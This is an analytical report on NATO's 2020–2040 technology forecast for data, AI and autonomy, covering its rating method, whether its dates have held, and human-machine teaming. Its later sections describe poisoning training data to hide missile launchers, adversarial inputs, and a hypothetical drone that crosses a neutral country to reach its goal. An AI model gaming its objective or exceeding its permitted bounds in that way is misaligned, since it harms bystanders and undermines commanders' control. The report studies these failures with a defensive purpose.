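# NATO's Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 on artificial intelligence, data and autonomy

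## How the report was made and what its ratings mean

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* is a 20-year forecast of technologies likely to change how the forces of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) operate. D.F. Reding and J. Eaton wrote it in the Office of the Chief Scientist at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The office is part of the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which runs collaborative defence research among member states. The STO published the report in March 2020, with a foreword by Bryan Wells, the Chief Scientist.

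The forecast covers eight "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs): data, artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy, space, hypersonics, quantum technologies, biotechnology and materials. An emerging technology should mature between 2020 and 2040, and is either not yet widely used or still unclear in its effects on defence. A disruptive technology should have a major effect on NATO in the same period. Reding and Eaton classed data, AI and autonomy as mainly disruptive because each builds on decades of earlier work. They thought the military effects of these three technologies had either begun or were five to ten years away.

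Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 uses "data" to mean very large, fast-moving or unreliable data sets and the methods for making sense of them. AI is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose its own course of action toward a goal in uncertain conditions, and it comes in degrees.

### Purpose and status

Reding and Eaton wanted to improve the alliance's understanding of how science could help or threaten its military operations. They meant the report to give senior officials an overview of threats and opportunities, and to give staff officers some guidance in designing future forces. NATO also named opinion-makers and technical experts as intended readers in its launch statement. In the same statement, Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, promised that the report would "guide research at NATO and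 our Allies".

A disclaimer on the opening pages says the report does not represent the official position of NATO or any government, and calls it "considered advice" to their leaders. The NATO Science and Technology Organization printed the same disclaimer in *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, by Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, and in its *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, so the wording is standard and not a sign of particular doubt about the 2020 edition.

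The choice of technologies was partly political. In October 2019 NATO defence ministers approved a roadmap for seven EDTs, meant to organise the alliance's work on them and to help members think through deterrence, law, ethics and arms control. NATO leaders endorsed the technologies in London that December. The STO's scientists had helped draw up the list, and Reding and Eaton say that their research informed the roadmap, which in turn shaped their report. They then added an eighth technology, materials, based on the STO's own foresight work.

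An earlier list, in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Tech Trends Report 2017*, which the 2020 report replaced, had twelve entries, including social media, unmanned air vehicles and "everywhere computing". Two workshops in 2018 produced a list of ten, including energy and "computing superiority". AI appears in every version, but quantum technology first gets its own entry in the ministers' list. Reding and Eaton acknowledge that their grouping is one of many possible ones but argue that it is useful.

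### The inputs

According to Appendix I, much of the report's material came from Technology Watch Cards, short assessments in which the STO's expert panels record how mature a technology is and what it might do for NATO or its adversaries. There were almost 100 cards, current as of February 2019, and Reding and Eaton drew on both their text and their judgements. The STO also runs von Kármán Horizon Scans, quick studies that bring scientists and senior officers together for two to six months on one subject. The completed scans covered laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D optical imaging, but not AI, data or autonomy.

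At the two unclassified workshops in 2018, scientists from NATO and partner countries met military personnel to identify technologies and judge their disruptive effect. They also named ethics, culture and the environment as disruptive themes. The organisers used early versions of the report's "conjecture cards", which each describe an imagined use of a technology in a sentence or so. Each technology appendix ends with a set of them. One of the nine cards on materials describes climbing walls with sticky material on the hands and feet. The cards have no dates or ratings, and Reding and Eaton warn readers not to take them as a sign of what NATO is researching.

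The rest of the report's evidence comes from existing documents. Some describe national research programmes, including the budget of the US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force's science strategy. Many others are earlier forecasts by defence ministries, think tanks and consultancies. These include Lockheed Martin's page on trends in defence and Deloitte's annual technology report. Several of these works summarise other forecasts. For example, a US Army study that the report uses more than once is subtitled *A Synthesis of Leading Forecasts*. When such sources agree, they may be drawing on the same few originals, so their agreement is weaker support than the number of titles suggests.

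NATO announced that the report draws on the insights of "some 6000 scientists, engineers and analysts". That is the size of the research network of the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), whose *2020 Highlights* gives the same number for everyone in the network. Appendix I gives no indication that anyone polled them. The report drew on their knowledge through panels, cards and workshops, and the appendix does not give the number of people who wrote the cards or attended the workshops.

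### The four ratings

Reding and Eaton split the eight EDTs into 27 "technology focus areas", such as applied AI or human-machine teaming, and gave each area four ratings. They did not rate AI or autonomy as a whole because the parts of a technology mature at different speeds.

| Rating | Meaning | Values | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Expected gain in a military characteristic such as speed, range, accuracy, lethality or affordability | Moderate (10–50%), high (50–100%), revolutionary (over 100%, or a task once thought impractical or impossible) | Earlier trend studies, the 2018 workshops, STO technology watch |
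| Attention | Position on a cycle of publicity | Trigger, expectation, disillusionment, enlightenment, productivity | Gartner's charts, other forecasts, STO technology watch, Google searches |
| Technology readiness level (TRL) | Present maturity | 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in real missions) | STO technology watch, other forecasts, published TRL calculators |
| Horizon | Year of full maturity | 2025, 2030, 2035 or 2040 | None given in the chapter that explains the ratings |

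The impact scale follows a 2018 study by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which he later shortened as *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2020). Reding and Eaton rightly call their use of it "somewhat subjective and imprecise". The percentages have no baseline, so readers cannot tell from a rating of "revolutionary" which characteristic will double, or compared with which existing system. The scale also starts at 10%, and Reding and Eaton only considered technologies they already expected to matter, so the tables could not show that a technology was unimportant.

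The attention rating measures how much people are talking about a technology. The consultancy Gartner popularised the idea that new technologies bring a burst of excitement and then disappointment before people learn what they are good for. Reding and Eaton cite critics of this "hype cycle" and accept that placing a technology on the curve is problematic, so they kept only five broad stages. They compared Gartner's charts for 2018 and 2019 with worldwide Google searches since 2004, smoothed over 12 months and scaled so that the busiest point equals 100. The curves did not match. Google's data reflect interest of any kind, favourable or not, whereas Gartner's curve is an idealised picture of expectations. Reding and Eaton found both useful but give no rule for combining them.

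The TRL scale comes from the US space agency NASA and is the most objective of the four, because each level describes something an engineer can check. Level 4 means that a component works in a laboratory, and level 6 that a prototype works in relevant conditions. But the scale is meant to rate a particular system, and a focus area such as "advanced algorithms" contains thousands of systems, which makes it hard to give the area a single level. In the materials appendix, for example, the text puts 3D printing for military use between 4 and 6, while the table lists it at 7.

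Most readers will look for the horizon rating, which does not follow from the readiness level. Advanced analytics has a TRL of 4 and a horizon of 2025, while applied AI has a higher TRL of 6 but a later horizon of 2030. The horizons must also reflect a judgement about the pace of progress, but *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* does not explain how that judgement was made. A report by Wilton Park, a British conference centre, on a later NATO futures workshop says the scientist's job is to give a "best estimate" of the time to maturity. The horizons are probably best read that way, as central guesses rounded to five years.

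### Uncertainty and track record

None of the 27 rows has a probability, a margin of error or a note of dissent. The prose gives a little more information about uncertainty. For instance, Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 puts general-purpose quantum computing at least 15 to 20 years away and calls human-level AI "unlikely" within 20 years, but it never ties such words to numbers. Appendix I mentions a "vigorous debate" in 2019 among the STO, NATO's international staff and Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for future forces. It does not record who disagreed about what, so readers cannot tell which dates every expert accepted and which were disputed.

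The ratings reflect the informed opinion of NATO's scientists around 2019 about which technologies would arrive early or late and where the largest gains would be. They don't measure how likely any of these outcomes were.

Reding and Eaton rely on *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, for evidence that this kind of forecasting works. Kott and Perconti, both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected five works from the 1990s, including a novel, that had predicted the military technology of 2020. They extracted 81 predictions, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior army scientists then scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as true if the system it described had passed its qualification tests, was on sale or was in use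 anywhere in the world.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored higher (0.87) than those about weapons, protection and vehicles (0.65), which is encouraging for a report on data and AI. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the figure for the NATO Defense College and recommended such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

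The result supports less of the 2020 report than it first appears to. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to check and removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". They did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. Timing hardly affected the scores, since a system that appeared long before 2020 still counted as a success. They cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that did test timing. To pass, a forecast's date had to be correct to within 30% of the forecast period, or six years either way for a 20-year forecast. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than a decade ahead passed.

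The forecasts also differ in what they claim. The 0.76 is for statements that a particular kind of system would exist, while many of NATO's focus areas are broader and closer to the vague statements that Kott and Perconti excluded. They did not score impact, because it is often impossible to observe without a sizeable war. Their study therefore gives some support to the claim that NATO's scientists picked real directions of research, weak support to the dates, and none to the impact percentages.

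### Criticism and reply

The fullest published criticism concerns a later edition. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that the 2025 report has an opaque method and is technologically determinist, biased toward the West, weak on ethics and too reliant on straight-line trends. The article's notes misdate the NATO report to 2023, and some of its references do not match the claims they are cited for, but its objections are still worth testing against the 2020 edition.

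The 2020 report explains its method better than the 2025 edition does. Its account of sources runs to ten pages, whereas the 2025 edition's methodology and list of contributors start on the same page. But the 2020 report has the same specific gaps that are criticized in the article. Appendix I does not explain how the STO chose its experts, or whether they revised their views after seeing one another's, as in the Delphi method of structured polling. It also does not show how multiple cards were combined into a single rating. The bibliography lists Eaton's summary of the workshops without a link.

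It is partly fair to accuse the report of determinism, the view that technology drives events and societies merely adjust. Reding and Eaton close their main chapter by quoting a 1970 book by Stefan Possony and Jerry Pournelle, who wrote that technology "has a momentum of its own" and that nobody can stop it. They conclude that NATO has "little choice but to adapt". Earlier in the chapter, they take nearly the opposite view, quoting the military historian Williamson Murray, who thought that good concepts of fighting matter more than sophisticated equipment. They add that culture, policy and ethics will have to change as much as the technology does.

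Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 cautions at the outset that technologies rarely develop in a simple linear way, and later calls the outcome "fundamentally uncertain either in result or timeline". A table with one year per row has no place for this caveat, so it is lost when people copy the table.

The report defends forecasting on the grounds that preparation has value even when the prediction fails. It cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and its methodology appendix opens with Henri Poincaré's line that it is better to foresee without certainty than not to foresee at all. Kott and Perconti, whom the report cites as its main support for the accuracy of such forecasts, disagree. They write that an inaccurate and possibly misleading forecast is worse than none. Which view is right depends on how the forecast is used. A wrong date does little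 harm to officers thinking through what an adversary might field, but it can waste money when an official is deciding which research to fund this year, and Geoană had promised that the report would guide research. If the value lies in the planning, the missing record of the 2019 debate is also a more serious loss, because the arguments were the part most worth keeping.

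## The forecast dates and military impact, and how they have held up

Data, AI and autonomy account for 11 of the 27 technology focus areas that Reding and Eaton rated. They expected four of the 11 to mature by 2025, six by 2030 and one by 2035.

| Technology | Focus area | Impact | Attention | TRL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Advanced analytics | Revolutionary | Expectation | 4 | 2025 |
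| Data | Communications | High | Enlightenment | 6 | 2030 |
| Data | Advanced decision making | Revolutionary | Disillusionment | 6 | 2025 |
| Data | Sensors | High | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
| AI | Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
| AI | Applied AI | Revolutionary | Expectation | 6 | 2030 |
| AI | Human-machine symbiosis | High | Trigger | 4 | 2035 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous systems | Revolutionary | Expectation | 6 | 2025 |
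| Autonomy | Human-machine teaming | Revolutionary | Trigger | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous behaviour | High | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Countermeasures | High | Disillusionment | 5 | 2025 |

These three technologies received six of the forecast's seven "revolutionary" ratings, and quantum information science received the other. None of the 11 areas has the lowest impact rating, and all are between TRL 4 and TRL 6, so readiness barely distinguishes them.

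Advanced analytics was forecast to mature five years before applied AI, even though it was less ready. If full maturity means TRL 9, analytics had to advance five levels in five years, more than three times as fast as applied AI, which had to advance three levels in ten.

The report's text suggests some reasons for expecting analytics to mature before AI. Industry was already investing heavily in analytics, and NATO could adapt the results. Most existing AI applications were brittle, and the allies still had to agree on how to check and approve AI systems for operations. But Reding and Eaton also count AI among the methods of advanced analytics, along with optimisation, simulation and operational research. Analytics that depends on AI could hardly mature five years before applied AI does. The dates are consistent only if the 2025 horizon refers mostly to the older methods, which the table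 does not indicate.

### Decision advantage

The military case for all three technologies is that they provide "decision advantage", the ability to decide faster and better than an opponent because of better information and analysis. Reding and Eaton describe this contest using the OODA loop, a common military model in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

Cheap sensors on vehicles, soldiers, satellites and ordinary connected devices collect data. Processors close to the sensors filter the data before sending it on, which saves bandwidth and time. Analytics software then combines the filtered data into a picture of the situation, predicts what may happen next and suggests courses of action. A commander chooses one, and autonomous vehicles or software agents carry out part of it. The vehicles have their own sensors, so their actions produce new observations and the loop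 starts again. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has understood the previous move.

Reding and Eaton examined six combinations of technologies and expected data, AI and autonomy to disrupt the alliance most over the following ten years. They reasoned that each of the three eases a limit on the others. Sensors produce more data than people can read. One estimate they cite put world data production at 44 trillion gigabytes in 2020, growing about 60% a year, or more than a hundredfold in a decade. AI can sort data on that scale and needs large data sets for training. Autonomous systems need AI to act without constant instructions, and they collect more data as they operate. The combination was also closer to use than the others. They expected data and quantum technology, for example, to take 15 to 20 years to have much effect together.

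Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 predicted that AI for intelligence analysis would search the full range of sensors and archives at once. It would learn "patterns of life", the normal routines of a person or place, and flag departures from them. An analyst could then combine radar tracks with social media posts instead of studying each separately.

In logistics, sensors in a vehicle or missile would send data on its condition to a "digital twin", a detailed virtual model of that individual item. The model would predict failures, so mechanics could replace a part before it broke and planners would know which vehicles they could rely on. Reding and Eaton thought NATO could adopt this early because commercial firms face much the same problem.

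A swarm lets a force replace one large aircraft carrying several good sensors with many small ones carrying poorer sensors, because the numbers make up for the loss in quality. The swarm keeps working when an enemy destroys some of its members, and it can saturate defences that would stop a single aircraft. Reding and Eaton expected that defending against a swarm would cost an adversary more than launching one would cost NATO. In 2020 engineers still had to work out how to get large numbers of moving platforms to synchronise themselves.

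All of this assumes that better information leads to better decisions, which Reding and Eaton warn is "not a given". They also warn of "the fog of more", in which commanders have too much information instead of too little. Whether data helps depends on how people, organisations and software make decisions together. This caution may partly explain why advanced decision making is one of only two areas in the table whose attention rating is at the stage of disillusionment, though its impact is still rated "revolutionary". The impact scale does not distinguish between making decisions faster and making them better, and a decision advantage requires both.

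### Autonomy

Reding and Eaton made two forecasts about autonomy that seem to conflict. They expected autonomous systems to be "omnipresent" in alliance operations "by 2025 and beyond", but they also expected fully autonomous systems to arrive more slowly than people anticipated. In the near term, they thought full autonomy would be practical only for simple tasks, such as a helicopter flying part of a supply run by itself.

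The forecasts are compatible because autonomy comes in degrees. The table likewise separates "autonomous systems" (vehicles, propulsion, sensors and software agents), due by 2025, from "autonomous behaviour" (the control of swarms and the more advanced AI that would let a machine act intelligently on its own), due by 2030. Reding and Eaton expected the lower levels of autonomy to be most useful to NATO in the meantime, and thought the slow arrival of full autonomy might disappoint people.

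This reading makes "omnipresent" an easy forecast to fulfil. The report's scale of autonomy starts at "fully manual", and remotely piloted drones were already common in 2020, so the forecast needed little more than growth in their numbers. The reading also delays one of the main benefits, savings in manpower. Reding and Eaton note that the uncrewed systems of the time increased the need for staff and the mental load on operators, so savings depended on the more intelligent behaviour forecast for 2030.

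The war in Ukraine has tested these ideas on a large scale. Both sides use great numbers of drones, and people fly most of them. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian forces relied on partial autonomy and that full autonomy remained a goal. Usually a person picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where electronic jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

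Even the smallest change within those ranges, from 20% to 70%, is a gain of 250%, well above the 100% that NATO's scale requires for "revolutionary". This is unusually direct support for one of the impact ratings, but it is a single estimate, and it compares guided drones with drones that jamming had already made much less effective. Ukraine is also not a NATO member, so its experience shows what the technology could do by 2025, but not how widely the alliance had adopted it. The forecast did well on the technology, since uncrewed systems were widespread and full autonomy was late.

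### Data and the Maven purchase

By April 2025, according to Wilton Park, NATO had removed data from its list of EDTs because it regarded the technology as mature. This gives some support to the 2025 horizons for advanced analytics and advanced decision making. The list had also gained next-generation communications networks, which fits the later date of 2030 for communications.

This is weak confirmation, because NATO's scientists helped draw up the list and were in effect assessing their own forecast. Data was also a fairly safe choice for an early date. Reding and Eaton acknowledged in 2020 that many aspects of it were well developed and that some people doubted it still counted as an emerging technology.

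NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is better evidence, since it involved money and a working product. The alliance's communications agency completed the purchase from the US company Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO said that getting from a stated requirement to a contract took only six months. Maven combines data from many sources and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan operations. This is close to the advanced analytics and decision making forecast in 2020, and it arrived in the year listed in the table.

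However, Maven grew out of a US military project that began in 2017 to identify objects in drone video, so the forecast was right about the spread of an existing technology. The purchase also doesn't show how well Maven performs. To justify a "revolutionary" rating, NATO would have to show that its staff now do something at least twice as well as before, or do something they once thought impractical.

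### The claim that AI research was reaching a plateau

Reding and Eaton were less confident about AI research than their ratings suggest. In the AI appendix, they report "early indications" that research was reaching a plateau and mention fears of another "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment. They cite two press articles for those fears, but neither is good evidence that research was slowing.

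MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) appeared more than two years before the NATO forecast. It describes a report by the AI Index, a project that measures progress in AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT professor who co-wrote the report, told the magazine that there had been real breakthroughs but that human-level AI was still far away. Systems trained for one task could do little else, and they failed when the task changed slightly. Michael Wooldridge, who led computer science at Oxford, wrote that there was "clearly, an AI bubble" and compared it to the dot-com boom. He meant the risk to an industry that had bet heavily on AI. Nobody in the article claims that research had stopped advancing.

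The other article, Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, is more relevant. It recounts a 2019 Wired interview with Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, who expected the field to "hit the wall" because the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said one experiment might cost seven figures, but nine or ten would be impossible because "nobody can afford that". Mic also repeats Wooldridge's remark about a bubble, so the two citations are not fully independent. It omits Pesenti's comment in the same interview that the field was "still progressing fast", which Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) quotes.

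Pesenti's claim was at least testable, but he was wrong about the limit. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold each year. At that rate, a $1 million experiment in 2019 would have cost $1 billion by 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

AI's abilities did not level off either. In 2017 Brynjolfsson described an inability to handle unfamiliar problems as one of AI's main weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) introduced a test of this ability, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to the test's organisers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

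Progress in mathematics has been just as clear. By July 2026 an AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. AI had not reached the plateau that Reding and Eaton thought they could see in 2020.

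### Human-level AI by 2040

The forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a much later deadline. Reding and Eaton define AGI as generalised intelligent behaviour at human level. They considered it "unlikely" within 20 years and possibly unattainable. Their only cited source for the 20-year judgement is a 2018 article in The Verge about an informal survey in a book of interviews.

For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked 23 prominent people in AI to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, all but two anonymously. Of those two, Ray Kurzweil of Google gave the earliest date in the survey, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The average was 2099, according to The Verge.

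The guesses behind that average varied widely. The three earliest were 2029, 2036 and 2038, all within NATO's forecast period, and Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* (2019) pointed out that several participants thought AGI possible within 20 years. Brooks later wrote that his own answer may have skewed the average a little. Without it, the mean of the other 17 would be about 2093, a difference of only six years.

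A 50% date also does not show how likely someone thinks AGI is by 2040. Two people who both answer 2099 could put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 2% and 25%. Ford told The Verge that his group was more pessimistic than earlier surveys, whose estimates tended to lie about 30 years ahead. Reding and Eaton cite only Ford's result. One of Ford's interviewees, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, refused to put a number on the breakthroughs AGI would need. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

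Expert estimates have since moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The technology research firm AIMultiple gives the result as a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. It also reports a survey of 205 experts from April and May 2026, whose median forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Those experts were asked to assume that AGI will arrive at some point, so without that assumption their estimate for 2039 would be below 25%.

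On those figures, "unlikely" is still a reasonable word for AGI by 2040, though less clearly so than an average forecast of 2099 suggested. Current systems are very strong in some areas and unreliable in others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. More than 13 years remain, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

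### The 2023 and 2025 editions

The later editions make it difficult to compare ratings over time and see which dates NATO's scientists have moved. NATO launched the next edition in March 2023. It again described disruption as either under way or "five to ten years" off, according to *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (2023), an article by The Alphen Group, a network of defence strategists. That phrase meant 2025–2030 in the 2020 edition and 2028–2033 in the 2023 edition. The shift does not necessarily mean that progress was slower than expected, because "under way" covers anything that had already arrived, but it does make the phrase almost impossible to prove wrong.

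In the 2025 edition, the NATO Science and Technology Organization replaced the chapters on individual technologies with six "macro trends" of about five pages each. These are evolving areas of competition, the race for superiority in AI and quantum technology, a biotechnology revolution, a resource divide, fragmenting public trust, and the integration of technologies and dependence on them (NATO, 2025). The title of the AI trend now emphasizes who will lead. The 2020 table gave dates for when each part of AI would be ready, and a reader can no longer follow a date such as 2030 for applied AI from one edition to the next.

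## Human-machine teaming, trust, explainability and reliability

Reding and Eaton say the aim of military autonomy has always been to combine people and machines into a team. The machine does work that is dull, dirty, dangerous or "dear" (expensive), while people still oversee the important decisions. Most of Reding and Eaton's claims about such teams come from research programmes and other literature, and some are much better supported than others.

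### The teaming model

Reding and Eaton expected semi-autonomous systems to matter more than fully autonomous ones in the short and medium term. A vehicle or software agent would collect and interpret sensor data and recommend an action, and a person would make the final decision. They cite no source for this division of work, so it is their own judgement. They thought risk would limit the use of this approach, because a machine can go wrong in more ways on complicated missions.

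A closer partnership, which Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 calls "symbiotic AI", would come later. The machine would ask questions, speculate, propose several options and explain how it arrived at them. An officer planning a supply run might get three routes, the reasons for each, and a question about whether speed matters more than safety. The machine would also need to understand speech, gestures and emotions, and have some common sense.

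Most of this comes from DARPA's budget request for 2020, which is good evidence that the United States planned to fund the research, but not that the research would work. Commercial language models already produce questions, suggestions and reasons in ordinary conversation, although dependable military use requires more than that.

Reding and Eaton take their definition of autonomy and its levels from two US Air Force studies, from 2015 and 2019. They also cite the 2019 study for the claim that autonomous systems will be essential in air and space. The Air Force is a good authority on what it wants to build, but it has an interest in the result appearing useful.

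The uncrewed systems of the time were far from this model. People operated most of them remotely and did much of the guiding, assessing and deciding themselves. Reding and Eaton report that such systems raised staffing needs and mental workload, citing a 2018 news story about the US Air Force's wish to reduce its drone crews and a 2016 study by Porat and colleagues on how people supervise and control unmanned systems. This evidence is stronger than the budget request because it concerns systems already in use.

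Reding and Eaton imagined a crewed aircraft leading several uncrewed ones, and one operator controlling many vehicles. That only works if each machine needs little attention. They were vague about how much such a team would add. In the main chapter they predicted that every soldier would act as a company (usually 100 people or more), but in the autonomy appendix they predicted a squad (about ten).

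### People outside the decision cycle

Reding and Eaton also forecast that operations in which people are not directly involved in the decision cycle would become more widespread and speed up strategic competition. They cite no source for this in their summary, but the wording is nearly identical to an item in a 2018 NATO framework on future operations, which they describe in their methodology appendix. The forecast therefore repeats that framework and is not a separate finding.

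In cyber defence, Reding and Eaton wanted software to detect and answer an attack well before an operator could understand it. This is hard to reconcile with a person keeping the final decision. One way to do so is to divide decisions by task. Software could respond to cyber attacks on its own, while a person still approves each strike by an armed drone, where there is usually more time. But Reding and Eaton never say which decisions software should make and which need a person's approval.

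The case for teaming in Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 makes human control harder to maintain. The report quotes DARPA's argument that military operations in new domains move too fast for unaided people to follow. If speed is the reason for using the machine, waiting for a person's approval gives up some of the benefit. Commanders will be under pressure to shorten the wait, and the person with formal authority might have only seconds to use it.

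### Two ratings for the same research

"Human-machine teaming" appears under autonomy, with a revolutionary impact rating and a horizon of 2030. "Human-machine symbiosis" appears under AI, with a high impact rating and a horizon of 2035. The two areas have the same readiness level and attention rating.

The methodology appendix links each technology focus area to research targets that NATO's members have agreed on. Teaming and symbiosis have the same three targets: human and machine interfaces, integrated human-machine hybrid forces, and human-autonomous machine teaming. Reding and Eaton note that the list of links is incomplete, so the two areas may differ in ways it doesn't show.

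Going by the descriptions, research on both teaming and symbiosis covers interfaces, controls and how people and machines fit together, but research on symbiosis also covers visualisation and explainability, the degree to which people can see why an AI system gave a particular output. Symbiosis may be the more ambitious goal, which would explain its later date but not its lower impact. If so, human-machine teams would mature five years before the explanations they are supposed to rely on.

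### How the machine fails

Reding and Eaton describe most existing AI applications as brittle. A brittle system works well on cases like those in its training data but fails, sometimes abruptly, on others. Software that learned to recognise armoured vehicles from photographs taken in a desert might miss the same vehicles under snow. Reding and Eaton blame brittleness partly on the need for large, carefully filtered training sets, and point to DARPA's plans for systems that learn from fewer examples.

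Poor data can mislead even a system that works as designed. If a map still shows a bridge that collapsed last month, a route planner will send a convoy over it. An opponent can cause similar errors deliberately by poisoning the data. For example, someone who can tamper with a training set might label pictures of missile launchers as lorries, so that the finished system ignores launchers. Reding and Eaton again cite DARPA, which was studying how malicious data could manipulate an AI system.

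An adversarial input is one that an opponent has slightly and deliberately changed to fool a trained system. For example, a painted pattern could make a classifier mistake a tank for a bus, although a person would still see a tank. Reding and Eaton cite a blog post and a 2019 technical review by Wiyatno and colleagues. This is one of their better-supported claims about AI failure because the review covers a body of published research on the attacks.

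The last failure on the machine's side is unpredictable action, which Reding and Eaton call "aberrant behaviour". They see it as a strength as well as a danger, and cite a *Nature* news story about a program that taught itself Go and found new strategies. A program that searches for any way to reach its goal may find one that no person had considered. In Go, the rules prevent illegal moves and a bad strategy loses only a game. But a drone told to avoid air defences might fly through a neutral country because that route is safest.

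The Go example shows that such systems can surprise experts, but it is little evidence of how often a weapon would do so. Reding and Eaton discuss the danger mainly as an advantage for adversaries with looser rules, who could field weapons that are hard to predict. Those adversaries' own commanders would also struggle to predict them, which makes such weapons less attractive than Reding and Eaton imply.

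### How the person fails

Reding and Eaton name three human problems in one sentence and call them well known. They cite a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, on the technical aspects of human control. The Red Cross has a humanitarian interest in keeping people in control of weapons, but the problems are also familiar from other kinds of automation.

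Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. An operator might see that an aircraft is sending a civilian signal and still treat it as hostile because the software has labelled it that way.

A person who watches a process instead of carrying it out can lose situational awareness, meaning they lose track of what is going on. When one of ten drones suddenly needs intervention, the person supervising them may take a minute to work out where it is, which may be too long.

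Moral buffering occurs when people feel less responsible for an act because a machine stands between them and it. An officer who would hesitate to pick a target alone might more easily approve one from a computer's list, feeling that the system had already made the choice.

These problems weaken the main safeguard in the teaming model, which is a person who can catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias makes a mistake look correct, poor awareness leaves no time to check it, and moral buffering reduces the motive to do so. Better software can make this worse, because if a system is right 99 times out of 100, its operator gets little practice at spotting the exception.

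Reding and Eaton list research to make AI more robust, but they say only that designers must consider and mitigate the human problems. They also write repeatedly about building soldiers' trust in autonomous systems. More trust is useful only if the system is reliable, and trusting a system too much leads to automation bias.

### Explainability and shared approval

Reding and Eaton wanted explainability mainly so that commanders could use AI advice responsibly. The advice had to be ethical and consistent with each country's rules of engagement, the orders governing when its military may use force. A bare recommendation to strike a building gives a commander no way to check this. If the system also shows which images it used, when a satellite took them and what else the building might be, the commander can look for a mistake.

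Reding and Eaton also wanted the allies to agree on verification, validation and accreditation. For software that identifies vehicles in drone video, verification checks that it meets its specification, such as a maximum error rate on a set of test images. Validation checks that it suits its purpose, for instance that it helps a crew in the weather and terrain they will face. Accreditation is the formal decision to approve it for a particular use. All three are harder for systems that learn, because new training can change their behaviour after the tests. They called for new testing methods, again citing DARPA.

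They saw several obstacles to a common approach:

- Members had different standards for testing and approval, so one country might refuse a system that another had accepted.
- Members also had different rules for managing data, and different categories and training sets. Two versions of a system could then give different answers about the same vehicle.
- Companies might refuse to explain how their products work, since an explanation could reveal valuable algorithms. Reding and Eaton cite a 2019 legal article on the conflict between transparency and intellectual property, which is commentary about a likely dispute and not a record of one that had held up a NATO system.
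- Countries and organisations differed in how far they trusted AI at all.

*Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* proposes that NATO build its procedures on the assumption that AI can be wrong, just as people can. This is more useful than a general call for trust because it implies second checks and a way to stop the system.

NATO scientists Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, a summary of the STO's research from 2010 to 2021. They again recommended explainable systems, and wanted people and machines to improve by learning together. They said AI failed to infer context because labelled military data was scarce, and still listed resistance to manipulated inputs as a research challenge. Reding worked on both documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

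Granak and colleagues also recommended verifying and validating the human-machine team, not just the machine. Testing the software alone could reveal that a classifier is brittle, but not that an operator approves everything it suggests.

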